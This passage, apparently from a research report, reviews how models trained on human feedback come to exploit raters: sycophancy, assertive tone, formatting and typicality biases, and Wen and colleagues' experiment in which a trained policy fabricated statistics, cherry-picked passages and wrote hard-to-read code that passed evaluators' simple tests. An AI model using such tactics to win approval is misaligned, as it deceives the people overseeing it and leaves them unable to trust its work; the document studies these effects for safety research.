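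The result with the instruction to answer J is weaker evidence than it seems, and weaker than the result with key presses alone. The transcript after the instruction shows a person who often presses other keys, and a good predictor should rely on that record rather than the instruction. The record also reveals much of the task, since anyone who reads that rejecting a tree cost 50 points can guess the goal. Centaur did significantly better with the original text in every comparison, so the wording had some influence.

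The Centaur team did not respond to Live Science's questions about the test for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told Live Science that four tasks don't refute the general approach but do shift the burden of proof. The original paper partly answers this, since Centaur also predicted choices in experiments it had not trained on. But people's habits of repeating and alternating would carry over to new experiments, so Centaur could have relied on them there too.

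The most worrying result for simulating raters is the poor performance without a choice history. Preference datasets usually lack that history, so the simulation would have to predict a rater's verdict mainly from the answer being rated.

Critics also object that Centaur lacks human limits. O'Grady (2025) reports in *Science* that it could recall too many digits and react at superhuman speed. *Centaur: A model without a theory* attributes such behaviour to the absence of even the most basic constraints on human cognition. A simulation of the rater with three minutes would have the same problem, because a language model processes all 5,000 tokens, including the paragraph that settles the question, which she never reached. A developer could show the model only a fifth of the passage, but would have to guess which fifth she would read.

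A separate complaint is that Centaur explains nothing. Pirolli (2025) describes it in *Not Even Wrong* as a step toward a model of behaviour without cognition. Binz concedes in the grant proposal *MIDAS* that such a model is "not explanatory in itself". A forecaster can do without an explanation as long as the predictions hold, but an optimizer searches for unusual situations, where an explanation would help the forecaster judge whether they still do.

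### Predicting one choice and simulating a whole session

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person throughout a session. Suppose a player chooses the left option 52 times, notices that it has stopped giving rewards, and then chooses the right option 48 times. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is correct for 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if that rule played the game, it would repeat its first choice every time and never switch as the player did.

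Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found that Centaur has a milder form of this problem. They had it play a game in which one option paid 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds reversed halfway through. Centaur predicted the choices of a simulated learner better than the original Llama did, but adapted less well to the reversal when it played the game itself. In some runs it kept choosing the same option to the end. In a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, it made far more errors than people do.

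They also tested the horizon task, in which people explore more when they have more choices left. Centaur didn't show this effect. Binz and colleagues had used the same task as evidence that Centaur behaves like a person, because it earned an average reward of 54.1, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options about as much as they did. The findings can both be right, since Centaur could match people on average without responding as they do to the number of choices left.

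An adversary like the one Dezfouli and colleagues built trains against a simulated player that makes its own choices. Centaur predicts a person's next choice well, but that doesn't show it would work as the simulated player.

### Training a model to explain risky choices

Zhu and colleagues wanted a simulation that produces reasons along with its predictions. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open language model, to reason in writing before predicting what share of people would choose each of two options. The reward was one minus the error, so if 71% of people chose an option and the model predicted 60%, it earned 0.89.

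They trained it on 13,102 problems and tested it on 1,462 others. Its mean squared error was 0.0148, or a typical error of about 12 percentage points. Plain fine-tuning gave 0.0144 and Centaur's training method gave 0.0155, and none of the differences were significant. An earlier neural network that received the numbers instead of the text had reached 0.0113, so reading text did not improve accuracy on these problems.

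Reinforcement learning produced reasoning that people can inspect. This reasoning mostly compared expected values and allowed for people's dislike of risk. Loss aversion and other biases appeared in it less often. When the researchers replaced the human data with artificial choices that always maximised expected value, the reasoning shifted to match. But reinforcement learning worked significantly worse than fine-tuning when the researchers started from a smaller, weaker model.

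Zhu and colleagues doubt that their method can find new mechanisms, because it seems to draw out theories the language model has already learned. They suggest that a model trained before Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory, their account of risky choice, would probably not have discovered it. The method could therefore help a forecaster choose among the biases in the catalogue, but it probably wouldn't add new ones.

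### Forecasting the results of experiments

Language models can also forecast experiments without any special training. *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) covers 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The researchers prompted GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, to respond as a range of Americans would under each condition, and used the difference between conditions as the forecast. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reports a correlation of 0.85 between the forecasts and the real effects, which equalled or beat the accuracy of human forecasters. Many of the studies appeared after GPT-4's training data ended, which limits how much it could have memorized.

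Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, compared predictions with the results of a large study of emotions and gender. The correlation was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. This training made their best model's predictions for new studies match the spread of people's answers 36% better.

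These correlations are high enough to make language models useful for screening ideas, but they don't show whether the predicted effects are the right size. Suppose raters prefer answers with a certain feature 55% of the time, and a simulator doubles every effect, measured in log-odds. It would predict a 60% preference, and its predictions would still correlate perfectly with the true effects. But if the feature started in 5% of outputs, training at β = 0.1 would raise its share to 28%, while the simulator would forecast 74%.

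According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. It reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another, and it distorted effect sizes. Interactions matter because an exploit may work only under certain conditions. For example, a confident tone may mislead raters only on questions they can't check. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a test on published field experiments in which GPT-4 chose the right outcome about 78% of the time, but did worse on studies about gender and studies outside the West.

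*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues that simulated responses can also look realistic without being useful for forecasting. A simulated panel might accept the same share of answers as real raters but misestimate how much an irrelevant quotation raises that share.

Reacting to a social media post is more like rating an answer than responding to most survey questions is. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction of human social media reactions* (2026) finds that simulated reactions predict real ones only modestly well. Simulations have done better on surveys. The same paper describes agents based on two-hour interviews with 1,052 people. These agents reproduced the people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later.

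A developer could test simulated raters directly by giving them and real raters the same answers with known errors, then comparing which errors each group accepts. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) offers a suitable measure, the equivalent sample size, which is how much human data an ordinary algorithm would need to predict people as well as the language model does. If a simulated rater's equivalent sample size were 200 ratings, most developers would do better to collect 200 real ones.

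### Language models against the laboratory adversaries

If language models made the same errors as people, an adversary trained on either should also work on the other. In *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had four language models from 2024 or earlier play the two-option game and the trust game. They trained a separate adversary for each model, using the method of Dezfouli and colleagues. The table shows how often each player chose the target in the two-option game.

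| Player | Before the adversary | With the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| People | No significant preference | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 38% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% |

GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 settled on an option soon after it was rewarded and rarely switched, even after a series of losses. People switched much more often. An adversary trained on one of these three models would get little practice at drawing players back after they switch, and a developer who used it to forecast human behaviour would expect a target rate of over 90%.

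In the trust game, tests on GPT-4 or DeepSeek-V3 would instead underestimate how exploitable people are. The greedy adversary earned 273 units from people, but these two models invested so cautiously that they ended up with more than their adversaries did. GPT-3.5 had been the closest match to people in the first game, but in this one it was more exploitable than they were, and its adversary earned 377 units. Its similarity to people in one game would therefore have been a poor guide to its similarity in the other.

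Zhang and colleagues did not test these adversaries on people, and their models were general assistants not trained to imitate human choices. Such training may not remove the rigidity, though, since Centaur also stuck with one option in some runs by Namazova and colleagues.

### A proposal to flag manipulative claims

A 2025 proposal would use Psych-101 to protect human judges from persuasive tricks in AI debates. Two AI models debate a question. One of them is trained on Psych-101 and allowed to use such tricks. A third model, also trained on Psych-101, gives each claim a risk score, and the system either withholds risky claims or shows them with a warning. The judge rates the truth of every claim, so researchers can see which ones people misjudge.

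The proposal has no results, and its author is unsure whether such a model could recognise manipulation in free-flowing argument. Psych-101 records which options people chose and doesn't label any text as manipulative, so a model trained on it has no obvious way to produce a risk score. The proposed formula adds up known biases using weights from published research, so it has the same main problem as the bias catalogue, which lacks effect sizes for this setting. It might work better to ask the model how likely a judge is to believe a claim in its original wording and in plain wording, and to flag claims where the difference is large.

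To be useful, the model would have to flag claims that real judges get wrong, and do it better than the same language model not trained on Psych-101. It would also have to raise few false alarms. Suppose a debate contains 20 claims, four of them manipulative, and the model catches three of the four but also flags 20% of the 16 honest ones. About half of its warnings would then be wrong.

Judges who see the third model's warnings would also have to reach the right verdict more often than judges who see the same number of random warnings, because any warning might make people more careful. The benefit would have to last through training too, because a debater that loses whenever the third model flags its claims will learn to mislead in ways that the model doesn't flag.

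### When the optimizer exploits the simulator

The same problem affects any search for exploits that uses simulated people. The simulator will score some text highly because of its own errors rather than people's, as happened with the reward models of Gao and colleagues.

A high correlation with human judgements offers less protection than one might expect. Suppose a simulator's scores correlate at 0.85 with how much real people like a text, and both follow a bell curve. If a developer generates 1,000 texts and keeps the one with the highest simulated score, people will like it 2.75 standard deviations more than a typical text, on average.

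Now suppose that one text in a thousand also triggers a flaw that adds six standard deviations to its simulated score and has no effect on people. The overall correlation falls only from 0.85 to about 0.84, so an ordinary validation study would probably miss the flaw. But a batch of 1,000 texts has a 63% chance of containing at least one such text, which will almost certainly get the highest simulated score, though real people would find it about as appealing as a typical text. A larger batch is even more likely to contain one, and reinforcement learning would then make such texts more common.

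Developers can reduce the problem by keeping only exploits that also work on a second simulator, built from a different language model. This doesn't help with flaws the two models share, which may be common because language models learn from much of the same text. A safer approach is to use the simulator to propose exploits and then test them on people. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* finds simulated participants unreliable as replacements for people in research generally, and similarly proposes combining their predictions with human data.

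Tests on people will expose exploits that work only on the simulator, but they won't reveal weaknesses that people have and the simulator lacks, because a search run against the simulator will never find them. These missed weaknesses probably include those that come from limited time, memory or attention, and finding those requires records of what real raters have accepted.

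## What preference data show about the errors raters reward

Preference datasets are the largest records of this kind. Each entry holds a prompt, two or more outputs, and a rater's choice among them. Developers have these choices before reinforcement learning starts, so they can look for errors in them early enough to act on a forecast.

### From comparisons to a forecast

Researchers first describe each pair of outputs by features, such as which output is longer or sounds more confident. A feature x equals 1 if output A has more of it, −1 if output B does, and 0 if they are level. They then find the weights w that best predict the raters' choices:

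P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …)))

This formula is the same as the reward model's, except that the difference in scores is split into parts a person can read. If a feature has a weight of 0.4 and the outputs differ in nothing else, raters choose the output with that feature about 60% of the time.

The weights show what raters reward. To tell whether raters are right to reward it, researchers need a second set of judgements from people with more time or expertise. The table gives invented weights for both groups.

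| Feature | Weight in raters' choices | Weight in careful judges' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.70 | 2.00 |
| Confident tone | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Bulleted list | 0.45 | 0.15 |

These raters give correctness more weight than either tone or format. But they would still prefer a confident wrong answer in a list to a hesitant right answer in prose 54% of the time, because the weights on tone and format (0.40 and 0.45) together exceed the weight on correctness (0.70). Careful judges would choose the wrong answer only 14% of the time. If the policy could give only these two answers and started out giving them equally often, training at β = 0.1 would make it give the wrong one 82% of the time.

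A right answer that is also confident and bulleted would score even higher. When the policy can produce the right answer, training should therefore improve both its accuracy and its style. When it can't, it can raise its score only through tone and format, so its wrong answers should become confident and bulleted, which is a level 3 forecast.

### Agreement with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful response in each pair. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's views. The fitted formula predicted 71.3% of the choices in a held-out sample, and a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72%.

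Raters favoured responses that matched the user's beliefs and preferences. This was consistently among the strongest effects, though an authoritative tone had a larger effect in some versions of the analysis. Raters also favoured truthful responses. No single feature changed the probability that raters preferred a response by more than about six percentage points, but even a 56% preference multiplies a behaviour's odds by about 11 at β = 0.1.

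Optimization had a less consistent effect than a positive weight would suggest. Sharma and colleagues tracked several kinds of sycophancy, including mimicry, in which a model repeats a user's mistake, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet. Mimicry became rarer when they used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses, but more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Ajeya Cotra had already raised the concern about sycophancy in 2021, and Ethan Perez and colleagues had measured it in 2022, so the analysis did not forecast sycophancy itself.

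The newer *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far each response sided with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The responses came from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (a website where users vote between two models' responses) and Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries. The table shows how often raters chose the more agreeable response minus how often they chose the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

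| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Many pairs were ties, but when the two responses differed, raters chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was for agreement with people who were right, which is not an error. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model may still learn from such cases to reward agreement in general.

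The last row is the one that matters for a forecast, and its sign depends on the dataset. A developer who used Chatbot Arena votes would expect training to make a model endorse users' bad conduct toward other people, while one who used Community Alignment would expect a slight move the other way. These figures also don't control for other features of the responses, so some agreeable responses may have won because they were better written.

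Raters can also reward agreement with a user's mistake when that agreement doesn't flatter them. Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers without internet access a user's misconception and two replies, one that defended it persuasively and one that explained why it was wrong. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They chose wrongly because they couldn't tell which reply was true. Flattery can't explain those mistakes, since the misconceptions were not their own.

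### Assertive answers and hidden errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, compared raters' judgements with a more careful check. They first had one group of crowdworkers mark ten kinds of error in 900 outputs, while another group scored the same outputs for overall quality. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

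The researchers then gave models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, collected judgements of 1,500 outputs, and closely checked 300 of them themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive outputs. They reported more factual errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The tone came from an instruction, so it did not indicate what the model knew. Raters who relied on tone were using a cue that someone else controlled, as they would be during training.

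Asking raters about specific errors may not remove the problem. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired a prompt with a response to a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these responses as irrelevant but also marked them as less factual, although the facts in them hadn't changed. A bad first impression seems to affect judgements that should be independent of it.

Across all the outputs, assertiveness and quality scores correlated at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues couldn't tell which caused the other, but they inferred that training on such scores might make models more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and the models differed in many other ways.

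### Lists, length and jargon

Format is easier to measure than tone because a program can count it. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong et al., 2025) compared chosen and rejected responses in 49,865 Chatbot Arena votes and about 170,000 GPT-4 judgements.

| Share of responses with the feature | Chosen by people | Rejected by people | Chosen by GPT-4 | Rejected by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% |
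| Lists | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| Exclamation marks | 18.5% | 15.8% | 23.3% | 21.8% |
| Emoji | 0.7% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 1.4% |

The responses people chose were also longer, averaging 192 words against 160 for the others. But a strong model may both write better answers and use more lists, so lists could appear to win votes even if nobody cared about them.

Researchers can isolate the effect of one feature by changing it and leaving the rest of the response alone. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite responses to be longer, more structured, fuller of jargon, more flattering or vaguer. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of the feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people, who slightly disliked the changes, and +0.36 for a strong reward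 model.

In a sample of ordinary training data, when only one of two responses was structured, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, where little else differed, their preference for structure was stronger and their preference for jargon weaker. People therefore seem to favor structure itself, but seem to have chosen responses with jargon because those responses were better in other ways. The reward models still learned to favor jargon, and they disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the jargon pairs and more than half of the vagueness pairs.

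A policy that filled its answers with jargon would be exploiting a flaw in the reward model rather than a rater weakness, under the distinction drawn earlier, so psychology would not have helped predict it. The covariance condition holds whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. More careful raters won't fix a reward model that overvalues jargon, but adding rewritten response pairs to its training data might. When Bharadwaj and colleagues did this, marking the jargon-filled response as the loser, the reward model's disagreement with people on jargon fell by 17 points.

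People were also indifferent to flattery in these tests, choosing the flattering response about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time. But the flattery was heavy-handed, with one rewritten answer praising the user's "insightful question" about the benefits of exercise. Raters who ignore such praise might still reward a response that subtly agrees with their opinion.

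A reward model can learn a preference for format from very little data. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues removed every response with a list from a training set, and the resulting reward model chose lists 51% of the time. They then added pairs of responses that differed only in whether they had a list, and always labeled the one with the list as better. When the number of added pairs was 0.7% of the size of the original set, the model chose lists 77.5% of the time. Nothing else in the data contradicted the added pairs, so the preference was unusually easy to learn. Still, the result means a developer can't dismiss a bias just because it affects few comparisons.

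### Letting the data suggest the features

All of these analyses tested features that someone had to think of first. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues used an algorithm to find the features instead. For each pair of responses, they turned both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and subtracted one list from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each difference from a few of 32 recurring patterns. They used a language model to name each pattern from examples, and kept only the names that also fitted new pairs. Finally, they ran the usual regression, with length held constant.

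On seven datasets, about four active patterns per pair recovered roughly two-thirds of the predictive signal available to a full reward model. The strongest effects included some that a list of cognitive biases would hardly suggest:

| Dataset | Feature | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
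| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |

Most of the Arena refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, but voters chose the unsafe alternative. A reward model trained on these votes picked the safe response in only 8.9% of safety tests, compared with 25% for random guessing. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal pattern, a model trained on the relabeled data scored 46.2%, with no measurable loss elsewhere.

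The sustainability result shows how a sensible judgement can turn into a bad reward. Most raters in Community Alignment described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, and the examples suggest they rejected environmental advice because it was irrelevant to the question. A reward model might learn to penalise mentions of sustainability even where they are relevant. The 14-point penalty for uncertainty in HH-RLHF carries a similar risk, since a policy could learn never to express uncertainty. Earlier work found that training on this dataset makes models overconfident.

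Preferences also conflicted between datasets. Users on Reddit and Chatbot Arena liked jokes and informality, which raters in HH-RLHF disliked. A forecast based on one group of raters can therefore predict the opposite of what another group prefers. Developers also often mix several such datasets in one training run.

### Typicality and the loss of variety

A chatbot may tell nearly the same joke about coffee each time someone asks for one. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse, and most had blamed the training algorithm or the reward model. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trace much of it to the raters. They cite findings that people come to like what they have seen often, judge easily read text to be truer and better, and question information less when it fits what they expect. They infer from these findings that raters have a typicality bias, a tendency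 to prefer conventional text even when it is no better.

Their model adds this bias to true quality:

r(output) = true quality + α · log ρ(output) + noise

The reference policy's probability ρ stands in for typicality, because that policy has learned from a vast amount of text what people usually write. The weight α measures the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the exact solution for RLHF gives

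π(output) ∝ ρ(output)^(1 + α/β) · exp(true quality / β)

If α is above zero, the exponent on ρ is above one, so the most likely of several equally good outputs becomes even more likely. Suppose the reference policy produces three equally good jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, and the shares become 97%, 3% and less than 1%.

The value 0.57 comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 6,874 pairs in which both responses answered the same prompt and had the same correctness score, and tested whether raters gave the more typical response a higher helpfulness score. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 when they used Llama 3.1 405B to measure typicality, and at 0.65 when they used GLM 4.5. Both results are very unlikely to be due to chance.

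The evidence that raters prefer typical text is stronger than the evidence that this preference causes collapse. The researchers fitted α to log-likelihood per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole output. For a 25-token joke, a weight of 0.57 on the average per token equals a weight of about 0.023 on the total. The exponent is then only 1.23, and the favourite joke rises from 50% to 54%. On that reading, typicality bias would contribute to the loss of variety, but near-total collapse would need a much weaker KL penalty or another cause. Answers matched on correctness may also differ in quality, since a conventional answer may be clearer.

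Raters may not be making a mistake, either. Someone who prefers the more familiar of two jokes may just enjoy it more. The harm appears only when the model tells that joke to everyone, which raters don't see when they compare two outputs at a time.

Typicality bias is a case of psychology explaining an exploit after the fact. The psychology was decades old, and researchers had described mode collapse by 2022, but the explanation came in 2025. The catalogue entry for processing fluency would more naturally have suggested polished prose around wrong answers, as in the table of predicted exploits, and nothing in it points to a loss of variety. Zhang, Yu and colleagues did derive a remedy from their account, which is to ask the model for several answers along with the probability of each. This raised diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. The result shows that the variety survives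 training, but the remedy might work equally well if something else had caused the collapse.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that fine-tuning on examples can leave a model with too little or too much variety, depending on the model and the data, although it accepts that training on preferences tends to reduce variety.

### Discounting comparisons that look biased

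A developer who expects a particular bias can try to correct for it before training. Horter and colleagues, whose artificially biased labels had cut a model's rate of right answers to 1.8%, tested a way to prevent the damage. A language model estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The comparison then gets a weight between 0 and 1:

weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (θ − D)))

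The threshold θ sets how suspicious a choice must be before it loses influence, and k sets how sharply that influence falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.2 keeps a weight of 0.95, while one with D = 0.9 drops to 0.02. Choices on the same question are weighted separately, so a rater who gets the Linda problem right keeps her full influence.

The corrected model gave the right answer 67.6% of the time when three of every four labels were biased, compared with 42.4% before any training. When five of every six labels were biased, it was still right 53.5% of the time. Giving all comparisons the same lower weight, or random weights, didn't help.

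But much of the improvement came from the judge rather than the raters. When Horter and colleagues made exactly half of the labels biased, the labels contained no information about which answer was right, yet the corrected model still reached 82.7%. That information must have come from the language model used as the judge and the 20 labelled examples per bias that the researchers used to calibrate it.

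The method also depends on the judge recognising the bias. For the 21 types of bias that the judge identified more than 85% of the time, right answers rose by over 80 points. For the four types where the judge was close to guessing, right answers rose by one point at most. So the method can protect a model against errors that someone has already described, but it leaves the others in the data.

### Predictions about raters under strain

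Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk state their predictions before collecting data, which few others in this field have done. They suspect that raters who work for long periods with distressing material come to prefer responses that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support, and that models learn to provide it.

| Prediction | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Raters' preference for unconditional validation grows with their exposure to distressing content | Companies' private records of individual raters |
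| Models show this style most on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on neutral questions | Tests of public models |
| Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on trauma prompts | Models with known differences in raters or conditions |
| On distress prompts, affected models validate more and redirect less toward advice or help | The same |
| On borderline safety prompts, affected models offer support where others give a stock refusal | The same |

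In one illustration, a fifth of the labels come from raters under strain, who choose the supportive response 15 percentage points more often than usual. This raises the overall preference for that response from 50% to 53%, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.12. At β = 0.1, that difference would more than triple the odds that the model gives the supportive response.

These are level 3 forecasts. The planned pilot study will give 200 prompts to three successive versions of one open model and measure how much more supportive each version is on distress prompts than on neutral ones. The pilot succeeds if the standardised difference between versions on this measure is above 0.3. That would show that the measurements work, but not that strained raters caused the difference. Only the first prediction concerns raters directly, and a company that wanted a warm product could produce the other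 four patterns on purpose. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also note that users had already remarked on the emotional difference between GPT-4o and its successors, so the third prediction isn't entirely blind.

### Broken correlations, missing features and rare outputs

Regression weights describe only the outputs that raters saw. Raters may prefer long answers because those answers usually contain more facts, but a policy can add length without adding facts, just as it can sound confident without being right. The original comparisons contain too few long, empty answers to show whether raters would still reward length in that case.

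Automatic discovery can find features that nobody thought to name, but it misses others. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because the numerical summaries they used are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. Their method would therefore miss convincing factual errors, the exploit that Wen and colleagues found. Automatic discovery also can't measure the effect of a feature that doesn't vary within pairs. If both responses always sound confident, researchers can't tell from the data what raters think of confidence.

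Rare behaviours are even harder to measure. A set of 15,000 pairs contains 30,000 outputs, so a trick that appears once in a thousand outputs would turn up about 30 times. With 30 comparisons, the margin of error on its win rate is about 18 percentage points either way, three times the largest effect that Sharma and colleagues measured. A trick that appears once in a million outputs would almost certainly not turn up, yet a long training run could sample and reinforce it.

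Researchers can deliberately write rare outputs and ask people to compare them with ordinary ones, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with jargon and flattery. This works only for behaviours the researchers have already thought of. A rare exploit that no one has thought of will usually first appear in the outputs of a policy that has started to use it.

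## Experiments that train models against raters

Researchers can look for exploits directly by having people judge a policy's outputs before and after training. Wen and colleagues did this in the study that gave raters three minutes, and it took about 150 hours of human evaluation. A later replication found serious problems in the setup of one of the study's two tasks, so the details of the setup matter as much as the results.

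### Two tasks and three training signals

The first task used the passage questions described earlier and trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta. The 35 evaluators were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. In the second task, DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote Python programs for algorithmic problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all the official tests, which averaged 34 per problem. Ten students, mainly from computer science and electronic engineering, had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests.

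The researchers trained the question-answering policy in two ways, each with a different reward model. One was trained to predict human verdicts on arguments about similar passages, and the other was trained on Chatbot Arena votes, which were unrelated to the passages. The labels came from people other than the evaluators, so any trick the policy learned from the labels had to work on the evaluators too. For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model, so they wrote a simple rule to stand in for the evaluators.

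### Approval rose without correctness

| Result | Questions, task-specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Evaluators whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |

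Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. After training with the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on problems that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed can't explain the increase in that rate.

The evaluators also kept up their effort. They used the full three minutes on both versions of the question-answering policy and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540). The average rise in an evaluator's error rate was clearly significant for both question-answering settings (p = 0.003) but only just significant for programming (p = 0.049), which had ten evaluators.

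As a control, the researchers rewarded the policy for true correctness instead. Correctness improved, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less. Reinforcement learning therefore made wrong outputs this convincing only when the reward contained errors.

The pay scheme makes individual approvals harder to interpret. In the programming task, a fully confident verdict earned $9 if it was right and $1 if it was wrong, while "unsure" earned $2. An evaluator who thought a program had an even chance of being correct would earn $5 on average by claiming certainty. The researchers wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against reading the stated confidence as a probability. An evaluator may therefore have approved a program on only a slight leaning, which isn't necessarily a cognitive error. But the scheme was the same for both versions of the policy,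 so it doesn't explain why approval rose.

### How wrong outputs got through

The question-answering policy invented evidence even before training, but those inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, whereas after training they supported the chosen answer. For a question about open-access journals, the trained policy fabricated economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason for agreeing. It also selected real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. It argued consistently for one answer, while the earlier version sometimes switched answers partway through. Its causal fallacies also became harder to notice.

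In the programming task, the trained policy's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the earlier version's wrong programs typically failed the first test. The trained policy's code was also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. It contained fewer obvious mistakes, such as reading past the end of a list, which evaluators often looked for first.

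These changes worked together in one pair of programs. The earlier version's program passed 58.1% of the official tests, but its structure was clear enough for evaluators to see that it had missed a condition. The trained version's program passed only 32.6%. Evaluators couldn't follow it, so they wrote three tests, and it passed them all.

Many of these tactics removed signs that had revealed wrong outputs, such as contradictions, irrelevant quotations and list errors. Bowkis and colleagues expect this pattern, in which errors collect where reviewers miss them. A forecaster could have listed such signs by asking evaluators how they had caught the earlier version's mistakes.

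Models that researchers build to mislead may be a poor guide to the tactics that models learn when trained against raters. A detector based on a model's internal activity had identified deliberately planted bad code almost perfectly, but Wen and colleagues found that a similar detector did little better than chance on programs written by the model they had trained.

### A reward built from raters' habits

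Wen and colleagues based the programming reward on a pilot study of how their evaluators worked. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complex inputs such as large numbers or long strings. The researchers therefore gave the policy a reward of 1 if its program passed the two simplest official tests and 0 otherwise. They counted a test as simple if many of the untrained policy's programs passed it.

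This rule, which combines two easy tests, predicted the evaluators' verdicts better than true correctness did (a correlation of 0.59 versus 0.49) and almost as well as another evaluator's verdict did (0.63).

A developer could have forecast from the pilot study alone that training on these evaluators' approval would produce programs that pass simple tests and fail harder ones. Wen and colleagues didn't present this as a level 3 forecast, though it would qualify as one, because they only needed a reward that was easy to compute. Part of the forecast was also almost certain to come true, since a policy rewarded for passing two easy tests will learn to pass them.

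The trained programs also passed tests that evaluators wrote later, which the reward didn't guarantee. Evaluators could still have found the faults by reading the code, but approval rose by 14.3 points. The habit seen in the pilot study therefore predicted how wrong programs would get through, but not that the code would become harder to read. That change may have contributed much of the effect by making evaluators rely on their tests.

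The same habit might even have supported a rough level 4 forecast. If an evaluator runs two independent tests and approves any program that passes both, a false positive rate of 29.6% implies that wrong programs pass each test 54% of the time, and a rate of 47.9% implies 69%. A developer could measure these pass rates on new simple tests without hiring anyone, then square them to predict the false positive rate. The forecast would be crude, because evaluators also read the code and a program that passes one test is more likely to pass the next.

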